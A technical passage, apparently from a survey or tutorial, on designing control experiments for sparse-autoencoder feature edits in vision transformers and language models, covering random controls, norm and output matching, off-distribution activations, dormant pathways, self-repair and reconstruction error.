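The removal results show why an experimenter also has to measure whether an edit preserves the rest of the caption. VISTA with DINOv2 removed the object from 96 captions and clamping removed it from 95, so the two methods look nearly equal if we count only mentions of the object. But clamping introduced false details in 84 captions, compared with 49 for VISTA.

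The grades still miss some damage because the instructions penalise only new details, so a caption that drops half the scene can get a 2. Invented details also appeared in 49 captions, which is a lot. When the researchers subtracted a direction to remove the cat from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. They suggest that the subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible.

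Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA beats the best vision-only method by 35% on removal and 47% on replacement, based on average grades. Those figures compare VISTA on DINOv2 with other methods on CLIP, and VISTA did much worse than both of those methods when it also used CLIP. Its advantage evidently depends on DINOv2, whose tokens better preserve the locations of objects. In a separate test with the same language model, the token that most activated an object's feature lay inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. An edit restricted to the patches showing a cat will therefore often miss CLIP's "cat" information altogether.

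A control run applied the same kind of edit to a projector trained in the usual way, without the SAE penalty, and removal failed in 88 of 100 cases. Training with the SAE penalty therefore made the text directions effective on image tokens. The experiment shows how a modified system processes those tokens, but not which features DINOv2 computes with internally.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that govern whether a model answers a question or declines because the image doesn't support an answer. They used a version of LLaVA, but they too edited features in the language model. They selected these features from activations after the model had processed the question and answer options, text that the image encoder never receives.

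The experiment edited six features on every prompt token, raising three associated with abstaining and lowering three associated with answering. On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while correct answers to the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either one is low, rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. Steering with ordinary activation directions and no SAE reached 38.2%, so the sparse features added very little here. Instructing the model to abstain when unsure raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but cut correct answers to 6.1%.

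The edit covers the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. It could therefore favour the "Unanswerable" option directly, without affecting how the model processes the image. The same approach helped a different model abstain on mathematics problems that contained no images, which suggests that at least part of what it controls isn't visual. To test whether abstention depends on particular visual features, an experimenter would have to edit those features in the image encoder and leave the language model unchanged.

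## Control edits that show whether the feature matters

If removing a "blue feathers" feature lowers the margin of "blue jay" by 2, the feature may not be the cause. The SAE may have distorted the activation vector, or any edit of that size to the bird's patches might have lowered the margin. A control edit repeats the experiment with one of these other causes but leaves the feature unchanged. If the control lowers the margin by as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the feature mattered.

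### Six control edits

| Control edit | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Encode and decode without changing anything | The SAE's reconstruction error changed the output |
| Remove a random active feature of similar frequency and value | Removing any feature this strong has the same effect |
| Move the vector equally far in a random direction | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
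| Make the same edit on images that lack the concept | The edit pushes the output directly, whatever the image shows |
| Edit a single neuron | The model's own coordinates work as well as SAE features |
| Edit along a difference-of-means direction | Labelled images alone give an equally good direction |

Encoding and decoding activations with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) without editing any features is a useful control only when the experimenter drops the reconstruction error. A good reconstruction score can't replace this control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which 96% of the variance in a vision model's activations lay along a single direction. The SAE missed only 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside that direction.

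A random active feature used as a control should fire about as often as the target feature across the dataset and have similar values on a similar number of patches in the test image. A random-direction control can match the ablation at every patch. The ablation subtracts $f_j(x_i)\,d_j$ from patch $i$, so the control subtracts $f_j(x_i)\,r$, where $r$ is a random vector as long as $d_j$. Ferrando and colleagues used a random vector of equal length in their steering experiments. The random active feature is usually the stricter test, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that later layers use, and subtracting it may have little effect for that reason alone.

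Images without the concept are most useful as controls for clamping, addition and projection. If adding a fixed amount of "blue feathers" raises the "blue jay" logit as much on photographs of cars as on photographs of birds, the edit acts like a change to the classifier's bias. Zero ablation does nothing on images where the feature is inactive, so the experimenter can instead subtract from those images' activations the average amount that ablation removed on the bird photographs.

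Editing a single neuron or the difference-of-means direction tests whether the SAE was needed. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation vector for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. If editing along this direction works as well as editing the SAE feature, the feature may still matter to the model, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the SAE. Because a neuron is rarely zero on real images, replacing its activation with the mean is a fairer test than setting it to zero.

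One random control is not enough, because its effect might be unusually large or small. If $k$ out of $B$ random controls have at least as large an effect as the feature, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 19 controls the smallest possible value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

### Why a random inactive feature is an empty control

Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, which was the weakness of the random ablations that Joseph and colleagues ran on CelebA. The result is known in advance, so we can't use it to learn whether removing other features would also have changed the label.

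If 500 of 49,152 features are active on a patch, a random feature has about a 1% chance of being active there. Suppose removing any active feature lowers the logit by 1, so the target feature isn't special. Removing a random feature from that patch would still lower the logit by only about 0.01 on average, so the target would look a hundred times more important than its control.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the SAE features of a video model, then removed the 50 features with the largest weights. Accuracy fell from 19.1% to 16.3%, but was 19.2% when 50 random features were removed instead. Random features have smaller weights on average and may seldom fire, and either could explain the difference. A fairer control would remove 50 other features that are as active as the top 50. The test also provides little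 evidence about the video model, since only the added classifier processed the edited features.

### The aircraft study as a model design

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* combines several of these controls and is a good template for a test on a ViT, although its network is a ConvNeXt. The classifier distinguishes 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The experiment covers eight hand-picked features, including landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings, and uses the 50 test patches that most strongly activate each feature.

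The experiment removes a feature at one location (local suppression) or at all 49 (global suppression) and compares the result with an unedited reconstruction. It does the same with a randomly selected feature. The table shows the average fall in four outputs and the share of labels that changed.

| Output | Local, target | Local, random | Global, target | Global, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
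| Margin over the closest rival | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| True-class probability | <0.001 | 0.000 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Confidence in the original label | <0.001 | 0.000 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Labels changed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The selected features have small effects, and no single one decides a label. Editing the strongest, which responds to wing and engine areas of the Boeing 747, lowered the margin by 0.352. Editing a passenger-window feature lowered the true-class logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, probably because the logits for rival airliners, which have the same windows, fell nearly as much. Reporting only the true-class logit would have overstated how much that feature helps tell the aircraft apart.

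Global suppression had about 14 times the effect of local suppression. Because the grid is averaged after the edit, this ratio for small edits is roughly the feature's value summed across all locations, divided by its highest value at any one location. The features must therefore be active at about 14 or more of the 49 locations on average, which is a lot for something like landing gear.

Blurring the image had a much larger effect than ablating the feature. Blurring a 3 by 3 block of grid cells around the feature's strongest location changed 22% of the labels, compared with 4.5% for a random block. The two results are compatible because blurring removes everything those cells show, while ablation removes one feature. The classifier seems to use the region, but it has plenty of other evidence there once the feature is gone.

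The random feature is a weak control because the study doesn't report whether it was active. If it was usually inactive, we would expect the effects of 0.000. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that removing any active feature would lower the logit by about 0.1. Choosing random features that are about as active as the target features would fix this without changing the rest of the design.

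### Equal norm and equal output change

A control is only fair if it is as strong as the edit it accompanies, and there are two common ways to define strength. Norm matching moves the activation vector equally far. Output matching makes the two edits change the output distribution equally, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For class probabilities $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, this is

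$$K = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p'_c}$$

For a small step of length $c$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, the two standards are related by

$$K \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose $v^{\top} F v$ is 0.04 for an SAE feature and 0.0004 for a random direction. A step of length 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.08 for the feature but only 0.0008 for the random direction, which would need a step of length 20 to match. With equal norms, the feature might win simply because the model is more sensitive to its direction. With equal output change, the comparison shows whether the feature directs more of that change towards the predicted class. But a step of length 20 may produce a vector unlike any that real images produce, so output matching creates a problem of its own.

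*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used output matching to test a difference-of-means direction that steered the language model Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with mistaken users. The controls were 320 random directions, each scaled to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The intended direction moved the score by 4.23. None of the random directions moved it as much, but their average effect was 1.12, about 26.5% of the intended effect. A steering effect of that size would therefore not be evidence for the chosen direction, even though it is well above zero.

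Directions only loosely aligned with the intended one (cosine similarity of about 0.3) still produced 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the general direction matters, but not that this exact direction is special. A stricter test of an SAE feature would include related features from the same dictionary as controls.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two standards directly, again in language models, in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept the dictionary and a group of 12 features fixed but computed the feature values in two ways, once with the SAE's encoder and once by refitting them for better reconstruction. Each set of values gave an edit that transferred the features from one sentence to another, for example to make the model prefer "are" to "is". They rescaled the refitted edit to match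 the strength of the encoder's edit, then measured how much the two edits' effects on the margin between the two words still differed.

On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the mean gap was 0.181 under norm matching and 0.021 under output matching. The reference edit changed the preferred answer on 175 inputs. Under norm matching, 11 of these changes disappeared and one new change appeared on another input, while under output matching the preferred answer was the same as the reference on every input. Most of the disagreement under norm matching therefore came from differences in edit strength, which an experimenter who matched only norms could have mistaken for some difference in what the two sets of feature values encode.

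Output matching had an advantage, though, because it set the strength for each input from that input's output, including the two answer words. When Zhang and colleagues left those words out of the calculation, the gap rose slightly to 0.029 and two answer changes disappeared. Output matching also wasn't always the better standard. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", it left a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.012 for matching the norm separately at each token.

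Some edits couldn't reach the required output change within the allowed range. In a harder test with deliberately altered feature values, 26 of 504 inputs failed to match, as did 24 of 40 in the corresponding gender test. The inputs that matched may be the easy ones, so an experimenter should report how many failed and what happened on them.

Neither study used images, so neither tested whether output matching would change any conclusion about features in ViTs. The formulas apply unchanged to a classifier's probabilities or to CLIP's probabilities over a list of words. For a segmentation map, the experimenter can average the KL divergence over patches.

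Matching the control edit to the feature edit by KL divergence would be a poor choice for a task with only two labels, such as classifying portraits as male or female. If the feature edit lowers the probability of "female" from 0.9 to 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.23. Any control with the same divergence must move that probability either to 0.6 or to about 0.996. Matching therefore fixes the size of the control's effect, so only its direction is left to test. Choosing the control's strength on separate images, as Luo and colleagues did with prompts, avoids fixing the size of its effect on the test images.

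In zero ablation, the feature's value in the image determines the strength of the edit, so the experimenter should rescale the control to match. It is safest to report the comparison both at equal norm and at equal output change. If ablating the feature affects the predicted class more than editing random directions does at equal norm, but not at equal output change, the model is sensitive to the feature's direction, but the evidence that the feature specifically supports that class is weak.

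### What a successful edit proves about the dictionary

Even a well-controlled edit tests only one or a few of an SAE's directions, and the SAE may still have learned little about how the model represents images. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. If edits work as well with these SAEs as with ordinary ones, successful edits are weak evidence that training found the model's own features.

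They scored the edits on RAVEL, a test for language models. An edit might transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
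|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The partly random SAE did as well as the trained one, scoring 0.73 against 0.72, a difference well within the variation between runs. The result for the frozen, fully random decoder casts much less doubt on the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, since it preserves every other fact but never changes the intended one. The frozen decoder beat that by only 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE.

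Training could also partly change the directions in the 0.73 result. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, directions with a similarity of about 0.5 produced 85% of the full effect. That experiment used a different model and a different kind of edit, but partial alignment could well explain much of the 0.73 score.

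Selection probably helped too, because RAVEL trains a mask that chooses which of 73,728 features to transfer, so it can assemble a useful edit from features that mean little individually. A similar concern applies to a vision experiment that searches thousands of features for the set that most improves accuracy. It applies less when an experimenter picks one feature by looking at the images that activate it most and runs the edit once, although Korznikov and colleagues found that the partly random SAEs also had easily described features.

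For four layers of CLIP's ViT, they compared by eye the images that activate trained SAE features with images that activate features of an untrained SAE. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They didn't edit CLIP, so this work doesn't show whether a partly random SAE could reproduce the blue jay result.

A successful, well-controlled edit shows that the model's output depends on a direction in its activations. To show that training the sparse autoencoder (SAE) also mattered, an experimenter should train partly random versions of it on the same ViT activations, select features from them with the same rule, and compare the effects of edits at equal strength.

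### Ablation specificity

A control edit gives a separate experiment for comparison. Ablation specificity instead compares the target effect with the side effects of the same edit. Bal defines it as the average fall in the target output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(y_t - y'_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{k \neq t}\,|y_k - y'_k|}$$

Here $y_t$ is the target output before the edit, $y'_t$ is the same output afterwards, and $k$ runs over the other outputs. If removing the "blue feathers" feature lowers the "blue jay" logit by 2 and changes the other species' logits by 0.1 on average, the specificity is 20. A value near 1 means the edit changed the target about as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

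In Bal's toy network, the median specificity was 134 (95% interval 107 to 167) for a well-trained SAE and 68 (22 to 106) for a degraded one. In GPT-2, the median was only 1.6 (interval 0.05 to 5.3), based on seven concepts. Real language-model features may be far less specific than toy ones, but the two figures also measure different things. The toy test activated one feature at a time and could measure every output, while the GPT-2 test used sentences and compared words associated with the concepts.

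These figures come from a second run with stricter control of numerical randomness. The earlier figure of 17 inert matches out of 22 in the degraded SAE came from the first run, where most of the matches were poor. In the second run, 3 of the 18 features that passed the matching threshold were inert. The earlier figure therefore makes inert features look much more common among good matches than they were in the second run.

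The ratio can mislead when either number is small. A fall of 0.002 in the target logit with side effects of 0.00001 gives a specificity of 200, though the edit has practically no effect. A specificity of zero can mean that the model doesn't use the feature or that the feature never fired, so Bal also reports how often the feature fired. An experimenter should report the target effect alongside the ratio, as well as the largest side effect, since an average can hide damage to a single class.

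### SAE features against simpler directions

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on images. It compares ways of finding a concept's direction in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It removes each direction from the model's final image vector by projection and passes the result to a small trained classifier. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on images without the concept, so it corresponds to the control on those images.

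The table gives results for DINOv2. Detection is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher along the direction than one without it. The table gives damage in percentage points for CelebA and for ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates two groups of images by the widest margin. AurA weights each coordinate or feature by how well it separates the groups on its own.

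| Direction | Detection, CelebA | Damage, CelebA | Damage, ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| 16 selected SAE features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 9.02 |
| Difference of means on SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 9.52 |

Removing the difference of means on CelebA probably does so much damage because many of the other attributes correlate with gender, which the classifier had to predict. Removing the average difference between people with and without such an attribute also removes information about gender.

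Applying the difference-of-means method to SAE features hardly helped. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the difference between two average feature vectors gives the difference between two average reconstructions. If the reconstructions are good, this is almost the original difference-of-means direction. The SAE helped only when the researchers selected or reweighted its features.

Low damage alone doesn't show that an edit removed the right thing. AurA on SAE features had a damage score of only 0.01, but on CelebA it gave each attribute a direction nearly identical to that of at least one other attribute, so it can't have isolated them. The SVM's result is more convincing because its directions were much more distinct and it detected the attributes best. On ISIC, the uncertainty is too large to rank the SVM above or below the two better SAE methods.

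Simple methods also did well when Zaigrajew and colleagues could check removal directly. They overlaid text on photographs and measured how much of the resulting loss in SigLIP's accuracy remained after the edit. For the word "husky" on pictures of cats, 11% remained with the difference of means and 65% with the 16 SAE features. For "church" on goldfish, the figures were 19% and 66%. In this test, the difference of means compared the same photographs with and without text, so the two averages differed in little besides the text.

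These tests show that the SAE can't be assumed to give the cleaner edit. But they compare directions in the final vector, and most of the SAE directions combine many features. The tests therefore don't show whether removing one feature in a middle layer of a ViT is better or worse than removing a difference-of-means direction there.

In 2025, simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did on the AxBench benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that poor feature labels were part of the reason. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several topics, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but it was still less effective than asking for the topic in the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because AxBench used one strength for all features and a different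 set of concepts.

Kravets and colleagues compared their caption edits only with other SAE methods, citing a 2025 result in which SAE directions beat the difference of means at adding and removing concepts. Given the SwordBench results, it is risky to assume that this advantage carries over to other models and tasks. The difference-of-means direction takes two averages and one subtraction to compute, so there is little reason to leave it out of the comparison.

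## Why a feature-specific effect can still mislead

Editing a feature can change a ViT's output more than any control edit does and still be misleading about how the model processes ordinary photographs. The controls show that the output depends more on this feature's direction than on the others. But the edited model may work differently from the unedited one, and the direction may represent more than the concept the feature is named after.

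### Activations that no real image produces

The layers after the edit were trained on activation vectors from real images. They still produce an output when given a vector unlike any of those, but that output may have little to do with their usual computation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common interventions on language models all produce such vectors: adding a difference of means, replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping a learned direction between inputs. They also explain geometrically how this can happen. If real vectors fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both real, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc because its length is 1.41. Removing "blue feathers" from a blue jay can also produce an unrealistic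 vector, because it combines the absence of blue with the blue jay's other features.

The simplest check is to compare the edited vector's norm with the norms of real vectors from the same layer. In the earlier example, clamping feature 2 at 5 moves the vector from (3, 2) to (4.8, 4.4) and raises its norm from 3.6 to 6.5. The experimenter can also measure the distance from the edited vector to the nearest of many stored real vectors, and compare it with the same distance for unedited vectors.

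A third check is to encode the edited vector again. The edited feature should have the value the experimenter chose, and few other features should change much. This is hard to achieve at the strength of 150 that Joseph and colleagues used. In 768 dimensions, an unrelated feature's encoder direction, if it has length 1, typically has a dot product of about ±0.036 with the edited feature's decoder direction. The edit therefore shifts the unrelated feature's input by about ±5.4, which could switch many such features on or off. Joseph and colleagues suggest that their steering may push activations "too out-of-distribution" for some features.

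These checks catch large problems, but an edit that passes them may still be unusual. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its average. They then shuffled the coordinates of that change, which kept its length the same, and applied it again. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, a small ViT trained on ImageNet, averaging reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and the shuffled change reduced it by 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small, and a check on the size of the disturbance would miss this.

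Distance has a similar weakness. If a real vector is typically 20 units from its nearest neighbour, an edit of 5 units in an unrelated direction increases that distance only to about $\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} = 20.6$.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance checks on language models. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. Across 1.4 million interventions on four models, nearest-neighbour distance identified these wrong-mechanism successes poorly, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.62. On a task about gendered pronouns, the AUROC was below 0.5 for every model because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to real activations.

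Measuring distance also produces false positives. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds strict enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones, in which the edit moved the vector only along directions that have no effect on later layers.

### Effect against strength

To test whether a feature matters at values it actually takes, the experimenter sets it to a series of values, from zero to about the 99th percentile of its values on patches where it is active, and plots the change in the margin at each one. A steady effect across this range is evidence that the feature affects the output on ordinary images.

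Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a useful scale for such curves. They compare two inputs that differ in one property. Let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's values on the two inputs, $m$ their midpoint, and $v$ the value that the experimenter sets. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 keeps the component's original value, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the other input. Suppose "blue feathers" has the value 3 on a blue jay and 0 on the same bird recoloured grey. Zero ablation has a dose of −1, so it stays within the natural range. A clamp at −10, like the negative clamp in the earlier segmentation example, has a dose of about −7.7.

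Ahmad and colleagues found that, in four language models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly between doses of 1 and −1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The response levelled off beyond −1, so an experimenter can't estimate the effect of a natural change by scaling down the effect of an extreme clamp.

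As an edit gets stronger, there may be no clear point at which the activations stop being natural. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measured how far steering moved a language model's activations from a reference distribution. The divergence followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as strength increased, at the edited layer and at four later layers. Researchers therefore have to set the limits of the natural range using the feature's values on real images.

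### Dormant pathways

An edit can also change the output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a linear network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units and its output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ tracks the input perfectly, but the output does not depend on it. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if something activated it.

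Now suppose a feature has the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and that the encoder computes its value as $h \cdot d = x/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating the feature gives

$$h' = h - \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\,d = \left(\frac{x}{2},\, -\frac{x}{2},\, x\right), \qquad y' = 2\left(-\frac{x}{2}\right) + x = 0$$

The output falls from $x$ to zero, as if the network had relied completely on this feature, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. The feature gets its value from the ignored unit, and the edit pushes the dormant unit to a negative value that cancels the real signal.

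Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2. They gave it sentences that named two people, described one giving something to the other, and stopped just before the recipient's name. The correct completion was the name that appeared only once. They swapped activations between sentences that listed the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

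| Part swapped | One MLP's hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though swapping the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores. The residual-stream result passed the same tests. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all information at that token has to pass through it. This is reassuring for feature edits in ViTs, most of which are made in the residual stream.

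In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the obviously correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. It splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the second part, just 20% of the effect remained, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion. They regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases.

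The toy calculation can't separate $h_3$ from the supposedly illusory direction, because the network outputs a single number that depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The part that remains has a length of only 0.45, but if it is rescaled to length 1, swapping it has the full effect for both directions. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Their argument is stronger for GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

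Later evidence, also from language models, partly supports each side. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen planted easily detectable pathways in models and trained directions to change the models' output. Between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through those pathways. Evidently, a search for large effects will find directions that act through a dormant pathway if there is one. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. The rate was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where they had deliberately excluded the genuine direction.

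SAE features should be less likely to mislead than directions trained to change the output. In the toy network, an SAE trained to reconstruct $h$ would learn the direction $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, since $h_2$ never varies. However, selecting the feature with the largest effect out of thousands brings back some of the risk.

One check for a ViT is to remove any part of $d_j$ that lies along directions in which real activations hardly vary, then repeat the edit. If the effect disappears, it probably came through a dormant direction. Another check, adapted from Liu and Chen, is to rerun the edited model with every later MLP neuron held within its range on real images with the same predicted label. Their version identified interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal ranges. When only the *combination* of neuron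 values was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, so passing this check doesn't rule out a dormant pathway.

### When an ablation seems to do nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature has no role because removing it has no effect. Another feature may carry the same evidence, or later layers may offset the loss, as in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment on CLIP's neurons.

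Removing components one at a time can understate their combined effect. Kousar and Zia studied MambaVision, a family of image models that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches as a sequence. In the smallest model, removing one attention block lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of 0.49 percentage points. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Across three model sizes and both types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

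Redundancy is only one possible explanation for such a ratio. Two pushes of equal length add up to 1.4 times that length if they are perpendicular and 2 times if they are parallel. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a control with disturbances of the same size and the same alignment with one another. For the six attention blocks, the control caused a drop of 7.8 points, which is large but well short of 20.6. For most of the neighbouring pairs they tested this way, the control reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. A test of a group of SAE features needs a control group of equally active features whose decoder directions overlap to a similar degree.

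These experiments don't show how often individual features back each other up, because they removed whole blocks and MambaVision isn't a pure ViT. To find a backup for a particular feature, an experimenter can ablate the other features before and after removing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this with attention heads in language models, looking for heads that became more important once a known circuit was removed. As a control, it removed other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to cause similar damage. Those removals didn't reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was disrupted.

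Some duplicates are easy to overlook because they have narrower names. Bal discusses feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in language-model SAEs. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire when a more specific one fires in its place. For example, a "bird" feature might not fire on a gull because a "seabird" feature does, and ablating "bird" would then change nothing.

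The experimenter can also measure how much later layers recover. Let $o_k$ be the output that layer $k$ adds to a patch token, and $o'_k$ the same output after the edit. If the experimenter ablates feature $j$ at layer $\ell$, the difference at the last layer $L$ is

$$x'_L - x_L = -f_j\,d_j + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (o'_k - o_k)$$

If we ignore any final normalisation, the change in a segmentation logit is the sum of two parts: the dot product of the edit with the head's class weights, and the dot product of later layers' responses with the same weights. If the direct part is −2 and the responses total +1.4, later layers have recovered 70% of the loss. For a classifier that reads the CLS token, an edit to the patch tokens has no direct part, so the experimenter should track the change at the CLS token layer by layer to see whether an early fall shrinks later.

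A model's output can recover after a feature is removed even without a mechanism that detects and repairs the damage. In 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* described the effect as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed a simpler explanation for much of it: some later components always oppose the feature, roughly in proportion to its strength, so removing the feature also removes their opposition. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the change to the feature, and 52 of those opposed the feature in this way.

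Suppose a feature directly adds 5 to a margin and also triggers a counterweight that subtracts 2. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the margin falls by 3 without any backup switching on. That 3 correctly measures how much the feature helps the model overall, although its direct contribution is 5.

Removing a feature also changes how layer normalisation rescales everything else, which can look like compensation. This effect was small in the language-model experiments, where Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* detected backups better with the normalisation frozen. An experimenter can check for this effect in a ViT by reusing the scaling factors from the unedited run.

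### Information left in the reconstruction error

Keeping the reconstruction error can leave part of the concept in place after an ablation. How much remains depends on what the error contains. If the error were random noise, keeping it would rarely matter.

In CLIP, SAEs leave larger errors for images than for text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports these errors for both encoders of several CLIP models, and in OpenAI's base-sized model the image errors were about 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as the text errors. The size of an error doesn't show whether it contains useful information. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the error in a vision model can be spread unevenly, lying mostly outside the direction that dominates the variance.

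Some of the error can also come from features that the SAE detected but gave too low a value. When Bal refitted the values of active features in a toy network, this closed 91.2% of the reconstruction gap of an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, but hardly changed the values of a TopK SAE (−0.05%). A good part of an L1 SAE's error may therefore lie along the direction the experimenter is trying to remove, while a TopK SAE's error more likely comes from concepts missing from its dictionary.

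A linear classifier trained to detect the concept from the reconstruction error alone, and tested on new images, shows whether the error contains information about the concept. Testing whether the model uses that information requires a second image that differs only in the concept. Suppose ablating the feature lowers the margin by 0.8, and ablating it while also swapping in the second image's error vectors lowers the margin by 2.0. The error then accounts for more of the drop than the feature does.

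### High-norm patches

Many large ViTs produce a few patch tokens with unusually large norms, mostly in plain areas such as the sky. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) summarises earlier findings that these tokens are less useful than ordinary ones for predicting a patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but more useful for classifying the whole image. The model seems to overwrite local information in these tokens with information about the whole image. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed registers, which are extra tokens the model can use for this instead.

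High-norm patches can distort an edit to "all patches", and how they do so depends on how the SAE scales its inputs. If it scales each vector separately, the same feature value moves high-norm patches further than ordinary ones. The CLS token also tends to attend strongly to high-norm patches. If four of them receive half of its attention, they can account for about half of the effect on the label, even if none of them shows the object. If the SAE doesn't scale its inputs, a push of 10 units greatly changes the direction of a vector of length 20 but barely changes the direction of one of length 100, so the edit may leave the global information in high-norm patches almost intact.

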